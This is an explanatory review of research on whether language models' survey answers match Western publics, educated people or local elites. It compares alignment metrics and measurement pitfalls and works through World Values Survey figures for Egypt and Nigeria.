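# Do language models match educated urban elites inside non-Western countries?

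## Three explanations of whose values a model reflects

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer survey questions that pollsters ask people. Researchers compare the models' answers with people's to find out whose values a model reflects. Most of these studies compare models with whole countries, and most find that models resemble people in Western countries more than people in countries such as Egypt or Bangladesh. A rival explanation is that models resemble educated, urban and less religious people everywhere, and that Western countries are closest because more of their citizens fit that description.

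A graduate in Cairo and a villager in Upper Egypt, the country's largely rural south, may well differ by several points when asked to rate whether divorce is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and how important God is in their life. Both count towards the Egyptian average, so a model whose answers are far from that average could still be close to one of them. Which of the two is it closer to, and is it closer still to a graduate in Boston?

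### The survey and the scores

Both questions come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has measured values in nationally representative samples since 1981. Wave 7, which researchers use most to test models, began in 2017 and covers 66 countries, with more than a thousand respondents in each.

Two political scientists, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, condensed the survey into two scales. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) explains that the scale from traditional to secular-rational values measures how much weight people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The scale from survival to self-expression values measures whether people are more concerned with economic and physical security or with tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*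 (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the scales, including the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. Plotting one scale against the other produces a map on which each country is a dot at the average of its respondents.

A model's default answer is the one it gives when nobody has told it to speak as anyone in particular. In persona prompting, the researcher tells it to answer as a person of a stated age, sex, class, education or place of residence. A model that can imitate a Cairo graduate has learned something about Cairo graduates, but its default answers may differ from theirs. An alignment score measures how close a model's answers are to those of a person or group, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. A high score does not mean that the answers are right or safe.

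### Models sit closest to Western publics

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models, including GPT-5, with all 66 countries of wave 7 on 144 opinion questions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored highest with the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and lowest with Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). China was among the six countries it matched worst. The countries at the top of the ranking were not all Western, since Mongolia came fourth.

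The country where a model is built seems to have little effect on whose values it reflects. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models 19 WVS questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, and a separate questionnaire on moral intuitions. Every model they could score answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was a Chinese national, reduced the skew only slightly.

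Maps of the two Inglehart–Welzel scales give a similar picture. In 2024, Tao and others placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked the newer Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical human, and its answers placed it in Catholic Europe. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models. Ten gave enough answers to plot, and all ten fell in the self-expressive half of the map. But a model's exact position is unreliable. Changing only the tone of the prompt, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries. It is therefore safe to conclude from such a map that a model leans towards self-expression,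 but not that it thinks like people from a particular country, such as the Netherlands.

Recent models can estimate many countries' average values fairly well but do so only when asked, so ignorance of other countries does not explain the lean in these models. Daryani and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate how people would answer, first for "a population of adults" and then for a named country. On a map where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre, the estimates with no country named were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the 40 countries' real positions. Naming the country cut the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24, though three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression.

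### What a national average hides

None of this shows which citizens a model resembles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that graduates make up a fifth of a country's people and rate divorce at 6 on average, while everyone else rates it at 2. The national average is 2.8. A model that answers 6 is then 3.2 points from the country's average but only one point from that of a Western country whose average is 7. Comparing national averages would make the model look Western, even though its answer exactly matches the local graduates' average.

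How often this happens depends on how much people differ within countries, and survey researchers disagree about that. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews the dispute. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and others replied in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units that shape values more than demographic differences within them do. If Fischer and Schwartz are right, a country's dot on the map is a poor guide to the values of most people there. Even if Akaliyski and others are right, the WVS average gives only a country's mainstream views, as Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) note in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*

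Researchers have sometimes treated "educated" and "Western" as the same thing. Haslett and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison of American and Chinese models, by Liu and others, whose only human sample was thirty Chinese university students. The students stood in for Westerners, on the assumption that young, educated people hold more individualist values. Haslett and colleagues' own data also show that nationality can be a loose guide to an individual's values. On the questionnaire about moral intuitions, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other individual Chinese people. They checked whether this could explain their result and found that it could not, because all twenty models leaned towards Americans by much more.

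### The American precedent

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study to split respondents by social group, but it covered only the United States. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. For each question, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with how each of 60 demographic groups had answered. The nine models tested, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, have all long since been superseded.

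Some of the nine models were base models, which had only learned to predict internet text. Their answers came closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Others had further training on human demonstrations and ratings. The answers of OpenAI's models of this kind came closest to those of liberal, well-off, well-educated and non-religious Americans. All nine models matched some groups poorly, notably people over 65, the widowed and those who often attend religious services.

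The education gradient, meaning the rise or fall in alignment score from less to more educated respondents, changed direction between the two kinds of model:

| Model | Did not finish high school | Postgraduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.801 | 0.775 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, feedback-tuned) | 0.684 | 0.716 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21 Labs, tuned) | 0.812 | 0.789 |

The tuned OpenAI model matched postgraduates worse than the base model did (0.716 against 0.775). It had moved away from everybody, but least from the educated, although people often describe this as tuning pulling models towards graduates. Part of the drop arises because the tuned model usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, while real groups disagree among themselves. This is also not a clean before-and-after comparison, because the tuned model, text-davinci-003,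 descends from a different base model than davinci. AI21's tuned model kept the gradient of the base models, so tuning does not automatically tilt a model towards graduates.

Later experiments make it more plausible that tuning can produce such a tilt. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) picked Pew questions on which majorities of two American groups disagree, including 156 that divide people by education. They tuned three small base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers. When the models answered directly, they leaned further than the training data on the questions it covered. Letting them reason first removed most of this excess. Tuning could therefore enlarge a modest surplus of graduate opinion in the training examples. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) looked at reward models, which score candidate answers during tuning, and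 found that different reward models rank American demographic groups in much the same order. If developers' reward models share a tilt, their language models may share it too.

The American work cannot separate the influence of nationality from that of education, because everyone in its sample is Western. An American postgraduate's values might match a model's because the person is American or because they have a postgraduate education.

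### Western, educated or local elite

The **Western default** is the hypothesis that default answers reflect the values of Western publics. Its best support is that the country-level finding holds across developers, with Chinese models leaning the same way as American ones. It also has an obvious mechanism. Zhou and colleagues point out that people outside rich Western countries are less likely to be literate, to use the internet or to have writing that AI companies can easily collect. But this mechanism also gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis, because literacy and internet access are unequal inside Egypt too, and the Egyptians who write online are unlikely to be a fair sample of Egyptians.

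Models also seem more secular than the American public. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 everyday ethical questions, on matters such as grief and marriage, to 27 models. The models mentioned religion less often than a representative sample of Americans expected. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions, since they picked them from a pool of 343 for their large mismatch. People can also expect a mention of prayer without being religious themselves. The result is therefore only weak evidence that models reflect the values of a narrower group than Americans as a whole.

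The **educated default** is the hypothesis that a model's default answers reflect values that educated people share across countries, so that education matters more than country. The best evidence for it comes from Europe, where Wightman and colleagues compared ten commercial models with about 50,000 individual respondents and found that the models matched richer and more educated people more closely. But country of residence alone explained about as much of the variation as fifteen social characteristics together, which counts against the claim that education matters more than country.

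The **local-elite default** is the hypothesis that when a user writes in a country's language or asks about that country, a model gives the answers of that country's educated urban class, even where these differ from Western ones. For example, it would answer an Arabic question about family honour roughly as a Cairo lawyer might, and differently from both a Boston lawyer and a villager. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because the language of a prompt does affect a model's answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that prompting in a country's language brought models closer to that country in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. DeepSeek-R1's score with China rose from 0.817 in English to 0.850 in Chinese.

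It is harder to know whether such a shift is cultural. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the language of the prompt changes models' political answers, but that no language has a fixed lean across topics. When languages were grouped by the answers they produced, the groups barely matched a well-known division of the world into civilisations, with a median score of 0.03 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A shift towards "China" also does not show which Chinese people's views the model moved towards. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) offers a hint. When DeepSeek-V3 simulated Chinese respondents' views on capitalism, it did worst with people on low incomes and those without a degree. However, this result comes from persona prompting, so it may show that the model caricatures poor people rather than that it shares the outlook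 of rich people.

The hypotheses make different predictions about how closely a model will match four groups:

| Group | Western default | Educated default | Local-elite default (local language or topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local graduates | Far | Close | Closest |
| Local non-graduates | Far | Far | Further than local graduates |
| Western graduates | Close | Close | Further than local graduates where the two disagree |
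| Western non-graduates | Close | Far | Further than local graduates |

All three explanations are consistent with a model agreeing more with Egyptians who have more education. The educated and local-elite defaults predict this pattern. The Western default allows it if Egyptian graduates hold views somewhat closer to Western ones than villagers do, because a model with purely Western values would then happen to match the graduates better.

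A better test compares the model's answers with those of the Cairo graduate and an American who left school at sixteen. The answers should be closer to the American's under the Western default and closer to the Egyptian's under the educated default. Detecting a local-elite default requires questions on which Cairo graduates and Western graduates disagree, asked in Arabic or about Egypt. Religion is a promising topic because a Cairo graduate may accept divorce and still call God very important.

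## What a within-country comparison must measure

Splitting an Egyptian sample by education and checking which half a model matches better is not enough for that test, partly because several quirks of surveys and models can produce an education gradient on their own.

### Default closeness and simulation accuracy

Default closeness is how near a model's default answers are to a group's answers. Simulation accuracy is how well the model reproduces a group's answers when told to answer as a member of that group. Santurkar and colleagues call these representativeness and steerability. They measured representativeness by giving the model only the question, and steerability by adding a survey answer or short biography that revealed the group, or an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat.

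Only default closeness bears directly on the three hypotheses, since a model can imitate people whose answers differ from its own defaults. Researchers use the word "alignment" for both default closeness and the ability to imitate, so the two are easy to confuse. For example, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) gave models the region, sex, age, class, education and marital status of real Egyptian and American respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. A low score for working-class Egyptians on this test shows that the model imitates them badly, but not how close its default answers are to theirs.

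Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, measured both quantities on the same people. They put 31 WVS questions to two small open models, once with no persona and once with up to eight traits of each American respondent. The table gives the alignment scores:

| Education | People | Llama-2-13B, no persona | Llama-2-13B, persona | Qwen3-4B, no persona | Qwen3-4B, persona | Random guessing |
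|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 45 | 0.590 | 0.610 | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.537 |
| Middle | about 1,130 | 0.611 | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.619 | 0.540 |
| Higher | about 1,150 | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.534 |

Without personas, both models matched more educated people better. Adding personas shrank the education gradient from 0.042 to 0.008 for Llama and from 0.058 to 0.036 for Qwen. The least educated group is tiny, but the gap between the two large groups also narrowed for both models. Someone who tested Llama only with personas would have concluded that education hardly mattered.

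### Scores for individuals and for groups

Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that the model gets exactly right. If respondent $p$ gives answer $y$ to question $q$ and the model gives $\hat{y}$, the score is

$$H = \text{mean}_{q,p}\; \mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This treats a 7 and a 1 as equally wrong when the person said 8. Normalised distance gives partial credit for a near miss on an ordered scale with $k$ options:

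$$S = \text{mean}_{q,p}\left(1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{k - 1}\right)$$

The table above uses this score.

Other researchers compare the model with a group's average, which can give a very different result. If half a group answers 1 and half answers 9, the average is 5. A model that answers 5 matches the average exactly but is four points away from every person in the group.

Comparing whole distributions of answers avoids that problem. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how little two distributions $p$ and $q$ overlap, by comparing each with their average $m$:

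$$JS(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} KL(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(q \,\|\, m)}, \qquad KL(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) prefers it to the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it is symmetric and bounded. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) scores a model's similarity to a country as one minus this distance. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison with Asian public opinion, also uses a Jensen–Shannon measure and weights respondents so that the sample better represents the public.

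Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. If every graduate answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always says "a fair amount" is at distance 1, and so is one that always says "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore chose the Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move, that turns one distribution into the other. Their alignment score over a set of questions $Q$, each with $N$ options, is

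$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N - 1}\right)$$

Here $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the model's and the group's answer distributions. "A fair amount" now scores 0.67 and "not at all" scores 0.

The choice of score can change the result. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested four small models on 143 WVS questions and found only a moderate correlation (0.47) between two common measures, the squared difference of averages and the KL divergence. For Llama 3, the correlation was 0.28. The paper also reports how far apart human populations are, a baseline that many papers lack. On the squared-difference measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart.

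### Why an education gradient is not enough

In this example with invented numbers, a model answers 8 to a question on a scale from 1 to 10. The score is one minus the distance divided by nine.

| Group | Average answer | Distance from the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Egyptians | 3 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Urban Egyptian graduates | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| American non-graduates | 6 | 2 | 0.78 |
| American graduates | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |

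In Egypt, the model's match with respondents rises clearly with education, from 0.44 to 0.67. A survey of only Egyptians would correctly show that the model matches graduates better than villagers. But the model matches both American groups even better, including Americans without a degree. This pattern is consistent with a Western default, so an education gradient alone cannot refute one.

The size of the gradient is also weak evidence about the model. The Egyptian graduates and villagers are two points apart, so any answer of 5 or above is exactly two points nearer to the graduates, and a model that answered 6 or 10 would produce the same gap. The gradient shows only whether the model is closer to the graduates (above 4) or to the villagers (below 4).

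Adding the Americans lets us compare country with education. Americans are three points closer to the model than Egyptians with the same education, while graduates are two points closer than non-graduates in the same country. Country therefore matters more on this question. Even American non-graduates, at two points from the model, are closer to it than Egyptian graduates, at three.

### What could separate the hypotheses

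One remedy is to adjust for how far each group is from Western opinion. If a third of Americans in the example are graduates, the American average is about 6.7. The villagers are 3.7 points from that average and the Egyptian graduates are 1.7 points from it. This two-point difference accounts for the whole gradient. With real data, a researcher can use regression to predict how far the model is from each Egyptian, based on that person's education and distance from the Western average. If education still helps predict the model's distance after this adjustment, closeness to the West does not fully explain the gradient.

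The adjustment only works across a varied set of questions. On the single question above, a model that answered 5, exactly like the Egyptian graduates, would also be two points nearer to them than to the villagers. The adjustment would again leave nothing for education to explain, so it would wrongly classify a model that matched the local elite as one that defaulted to Western answers.

The most useful questions are ones where education moves Egyptians away from Western opinion. Suppose villagers average 5, Egyptian graduates average 3, and Americans average 8 whatever their education. A model with a Western default answers 8, which is closer to the villagers than to the Egyptian graduates, so the gradient reverses. A model with a local-elite default answers 3 when asked in Arabic. We can't firmly predict how a model with an educated default would answer, because Egyptian and American graduates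 disagree. Testing for that default requires questions on which graduates in both countries agree with each other and differ from less educated people in both.

Some ways of selecting questions remove this evidence. AlKhamissi and colleagues matched 303 Egyptian profiles with American ones of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status, then left out the cases in which the matched people gave the same answer. This makes sense for testing whether a model can tell the two cultures apart, but the answers that Cairo and Boston graduates share are exactly the ones the educated default predicts. (The same authors also report scores without this exclusion.)

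Comparisons between countries assume that the same questionnaire measures values equally well in different cultures, a property known as measurement invariance. Wightman and colleagues note that survey researchers dispute this assumption. If Egyptians use high numbers more sparingly than Americans do, an Egyptian's 5 and an American's 6 might express the same view. Comparisons within Egypt are less exposed to this problem, though education may also affect how people use a scale.

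### Artefacts that can look like an elite default

**"Don't know" answers.** AlKhamissi and colleagues give a model partial credit for near misses, but if the respondent said "don't know", any other answer from the model scores zero. Suppose a model usually scores 0.6 and villagers say "don't know" on a further 10 per cent of questions. The villagers' score then falls by 0.06, as much as the larger of the two American gradients above, even if villagers and graduates hold identical opinions. Leaving out these answers avoids the penalty, but the villagers' score then reflects only the people who gave opinions and the questions on which they gave them.

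Models also skip questions selectively. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, while AceGPT-7B, a model tuned for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. These are among the questions on which villagers and graduates are most likely to disagree.

A within-country comparison must account for agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. If less educated respondents do this more often, a model that seldom agrees will seem closer to graduates whatever the topic. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found a comparable bias in the 43 models it tested, which favoured the option labelled "A" even when it was not listed first. Where "A" means "strongly agree", this would look like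 an opinion. Rotating the options and including statements worded in opposite directions reduces both problems.

**Midpoint and extreme answers.** *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' portrayals of many countries and found them close together near the middle of nearly every scale. It then adjusted its alignment score for this convergence. In the Egyptian example, a model that answered 5 or 6 to everything, or one that always answered 10, would show the full education gradient without reflecting anybody's values.

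Random guessing scores better with people whose answers lie near the middle of the scale, so its scores can partly test whether such answers explain the education gradient. In Taday Morocho and colleagues' American data, guessing scored almost the same at every level of education, and slightly worse with the most educated. Central answers are therefore unlikely to explain the gradient in that sample, though they might in an Egyptian one.

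**Uneven diversity.** Some groups agree among themselves more than others, so a model's score with a group depends on how varied its answers are as well as on which answer it gives most often. Suppose 90 per cent of villagers answer yes to a question, while graduates split evenly. On the Wasserstein measure, a model that answers yes or no at random scores 0.6 with the villagers and a perfect 1.0 with the graduates. A model that always answers yes scores 0.9 with the villagers and 0.5 with the graduates.

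Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that this explains much of the early evidence. When they averaged over different orders of the options, base models spread their answers almost evenly, whatever the question. Even GPT-4 was closer to an even spread than to the American census on 19 of 25 questions. Models therefore seemed to match whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers, and the pattern held for Pew and WVS opinion questions too. In the Pew data, the income, political and religious groups that base models matched best in Santurkar and colleagues' study also had the most even answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that tuned models' shift towards educated Americans is an artefact too. That is less certain, because the three models with the most training computation, all tuned versions of Llama, departed from the pattern when the options were in their usual order.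 Today's models are much larger and may depart from it further.

Dividing a national sample into subgroups can leave few people in each. Egypt's wave 7 sample has 1,200 people, so a group such as rural women with degrees may contain only a few dozen. If answers to a 1–10 question have a standard deviation of 3, the difference between the averages of two groups of 45 has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and a one-point gap could easily be chance. A list of the respondents closest to a model needs to be compared with the whole sample. If 40 per cent of both are graduates, the list doesn't show that the model is closer to graduates than to other people.

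**Correlated traits.** Egyptian graduates are more likely than other Egyptians to live in cities and to earn more, and they may differ in religiosity. The two Egyptian groups in the invented example differ in both education and residence, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Researchers can compare people who differ in only one trait, or put all the traits into one regression, as Wightman and colleagues' analysis of fifteen characteristics does for Europe. But adjusting for every trait can also mislead. If university makes people less religious, holding religiosity constant removes part of the effect of education.

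**Memorised questions.** The WVS questionnaire and its results are public, so a model may have seen both in training. Its answer could then be a partly memorised American average that has no bearing on what it tells users. Rewording the questions is an obvious safeguard, but it can make the answers less reliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced "How important is God" with a phrase about "the role of God", the question fell from sixth to last in reliability among their ten. Rewording also means that the model and the human respondents answer different wordings.

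### Whether models have stable answers to measure

All these comparisons assume that a model has a default answer to compare. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenge that assumption. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions for which they had answers from 15 countries. They then reversed the order of the options and varied whether they asked for the option's number or its text, neither of which should matter. These changes often moved the models' average answers by more than a typical difference between countries (the standard deviation of those differences was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

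Leaving out a neutral option can also create preferences. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as earlier researchers had reported. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time.

The measured distance between a model and a population also depends on how the model generates its answers. In Libovický's tests, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from the American public when the researcher sampled many answers, about the distance between some Western countries. When the model always gave its most probable answer, the distance was 0.188, nearly three times that between Germany and Iran.

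This instability can make the four-group comparison unreliable, even when it leaves the gradient within a country intact, and the four-group comparison is the one that could distinguish between the hypotheses. If a new layout moves the model in the Egyptian example from 8 to 6, the gradient within Egypt stays at two points, but the nearest group changes from American graduates to American non-graduates. At 5, the nearest group is the Egyptian graduates.

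*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four open families and measured how often each gave its most common answer across versions of a question. The average was 0.787 for questions about values and 0.849 for factual ones. Reordering the options cut consistency on value questions to 0.328, while paraphrasing left it at 0.888 and swapping in near-synonyms at 0.933. Most of the inconsistency thus comes from the order of the options, which researchers can average over. But if a model mostly follows the position of the options, averaging leaves something close to random guessing, as it did with the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested.

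Nguyen and Ahmad tried to put a number on the problem. For each model and question, they divided the noise by the signal:

$$NSR = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio's numerator adds the variation between repeated runs to the variation between prompts. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer on 25 of 29 alternative prompts. But the "culture" in the denominator is the spread between models, not between human populations. If all twelve models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even if that answer were far from anything Egyptians say. For a within-country study, the gap between the human groups is a better denominator.

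Several researchers reply that instability is a reason to improve surveys rather than abandon them. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and shuffled options, and report that their results held. In Nguyen and Ahmad's own data, the lean towards self-expression persisted despite all the noise they found. Kamal and colleagues conclude that survey scores need robustness checks but are not useless. Khan and colleagues deny that their work shows such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid", and recommend that researchers register their methods in advance so that they cannot pick the layout that suits them. These replies are convincing for large differences that persist across layouts, but not for a ranking in which two groups are a few hundredths apart and only one prompt was used.

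### The objection that surveys cannot measure a model's culture

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, reject the survey approach. They argue that what a group regards as its own culture often has nothing to do with class or education. For example, Portuguese people with every level of schooling love fado music, so sorting them by education misses something they share. They instead use 327 questions that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should be able to answer. They keep the questions off the open web so that developers do not accidentally train models on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36 per cent correctly when the prompt did not mention Portugal, and 78 per cent when told to assume a Portuguese context.

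That gap is another example of a model having more information about a country than its default answers show. But these questions test knowledge because they have factually correct answers, unlike the question of whether divorce is justifiable. The objection is a good reason not to call a survey score a measure of "culture", but we can still ask whose views on divorce a model's answers resemble.

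A more damaging criticism is that most scores treat each question separately, although people's opinions on different questions are correlated. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations and found that human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral setup that came closest to Americans on individual questions differed from them by 1.62 on the same measure.

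Simulated respondents have the same defect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared persona prompting with a model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from particular social groups. Fine-tuning matched the answers to single questions better, but neither method reproduced the correlations between answers to different questions. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared complete sets of answers from simulated and real Americans. Its ratio is about 1 when a simulated sample covers real people as well as another human sample would, and higher when it leaves people out. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on WVS questions. Drawing each answer independently at random from the real distribution for that question scored 1.16.

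Both studies test how well models simulate people, so they do not show whose views a model's default answers match. But default answers could fail in the same way. A model might match Cairo graduates' average answers on divorce, God and trust in strangers, yet combine those answers in a way that hardly any individual graduate does. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's full set of answers with those of individual respondents.

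Even a stable and coherent set of answers might not predict what a model says when someone asks for advice about their marriage. Nguyen and Ahmad make the general point that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid measurement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite Wang and others, who found in 2024 that models' multiple-choice answers to survey questions do not always match their free-text answers.

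## How values differ by education and residence inside non-Western countries

If graduates and villagers mostly agree, a model cannot be much closer to graduates than to villagers. The differences that surveys find between these groups therefore limit how much a model's agreement with people can vary by education. Surveys also help to find questions on which local graduates disagree with Western publics, which are needed to test whether models default to the views of local elites.

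### Egypt, Nigeria and India in the World Values Survey

For wave 7, the World Values Survey interviewed 1,200 Egyptians in June and July 2018 and 1,237 Nigerians in December 2017 and January 2018. The figures below come from its published raw counts for Egypt (World Values Survey, 2023) and Nigeria (World Values Survey, 2024).

| Answer | Egypt | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce is never justifiable | 20% | 58% |
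| Average rating of divorce, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | 67% | 73% |
| Men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | 89% | 65% |
| University is more important for a boy than for a girl | 30% | 41% |
| Would not want homosexual neighbours | 84% | 89% |

Egyptians accept divorce far more readily than Nigerians but are more likely to think that men have more right to a job than women, so neither country is consistently more traditional. Part of the difference on jobs may come from the answer format, since the Egyptian answers use five options and the Nigerian ones three. The real Egyptian average for divorce is also well above the 2 or 3 that the earlier invented examples gave to non-graduates and villagers.

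Wave 7 had no Indian data until its final update in April 2024, which added interviews from 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Researchers who used an earlier release therefore had no Indian respondents to compare with a model. A pooled study of 155 countries, described below, gives a rough idea of how large an education gap might be in India and Nigeria. The published counts for Egypt allow a more exact estimate.

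### The largest education gap Egypt could have

The published Egyptian counts of answers are for the whole sample and are not broken down by education or residence. But the size of each group is also published, which is enough to calculate the largest possible difference between the groups' answers.

In Egypt, respondents with and without higher education differ by at most about 0.2 points in their average rating of the importance of God, because almost everyone gave the same answer. Of the 1,196 Egyptians who answered, 1,161 chose 10 out of 10, and the other 35 fell short of 10 by a combined 51 points. Even if all 35 were among the 252 people with higher education, that group would average about 9.8 and everyone else exactly 10.

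The table repeats this calculation for other questions. The last two columns give the least traditional result each group could have had, which is a limit and not an estimate.

| Question | All Egyptians | Limit for higher education (252 people) | Limit for urban residents (536 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God, average out of 10 | 9.96 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Religion is always right when it conflicts with science | 99% | 94% | 97% |
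| Employers should put Egyptians before immigrants | 96% | 82% | 91% |
| Men should have more right to a job | 89% | 50% | 76% |
| Would not want homosexual neighbours | 84% | 24% | 64% |
| Divorce is justifiable, average out of 10 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

On the first three questions, educated Egyptians must be close to other Egyptians and far from most Western publics. Any Western public that averages below 9.6 on the importance of God is further from Egyptian graduates than other Egyptians are, and the American and western European averages are far below 9.6. At most 4 per cent of educated Egyptians can have disagreed that employers should favour their own nationals, while Western publics are much more divided on the question.

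Educated and other Egyptians could differ more on whether men should have priority over women for jobs. But only 69 Egyptians in the whole sample disagreed that men should come first, so at most 27 per cent of the educated group did. In the United States and most of western Europe, a majority disagrees. On this question too, an educated Egyptian is typically closer to an Egyptian villager than to an American.

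The limits for divorce and homosexual neighbours, by contrast, are so loose that they rule out almost nothing. Opinion on divorce varies widely: a fifth of Egyptians chose 1, while 8 per cent chose 10. If education divides Egyptians sharply on any of these questions, it is most likely to do so on one of these two.

Some comparisons are impossible even with each respondent's full answers. The Egyptian file for 2018 has no questions on whether sex before marriage or homosexuality is justifiable, and the latter is one of the ten indicators behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. Documentation for the 2012 Egyptian survey, in World Values Survey (2018), lists questions that the authorities deleted or that interviewers could not ask for security reasons. To test whether a model's answers about homosexuality are closer to a Cairo graduate's or a villager's, researchers have only the question about neighbours,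 which measures something narrower.

Small groups are another obstacle. The 2018 sample includes 136 people from Cairo, drawn from about 17 sampling points. If they were as educated as the country as a whole, about 29 of them would have higher education. Only five people in the whole sample held a master's degree or doctorate.

Graduates are also not necessarily part of an elite. Arab Barometer, a polling project that covers the Arab world, interviewed 1,225 Egyptians in September 2025. Its *Egypt Report* (2026) found that 38 per cent of people with at least a bachelor's degree had been unable to buy enough food, against roughly 60 per cent of all Egyptians. A study that splits Egyptians by education alone will count many struggling people as the elite.

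### Peter Berger's secular elite

The sociologist Peter Berger argued in *The Desecularization of the World* (1999) that most of the world was as religious as ever, except for western Europe and an international subculture of people with a Western type of higher education, especially in the humanities and social sciences. Berger thought that this secular group was small but much the same from country to country, and that it had great influence over schools, the media and the law.

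If Berger was right, models could resemble educated people by default because they resemble this subculture rather than the public of any country. But the Egyptian figures are hard to reconcile with a broad version of his thesis. At least 94 per cent of Egyptians with higher education agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Only seven respondents, at any level of education, rated the importance of God below 9, and one in 1,200 described themselves as an atheist.

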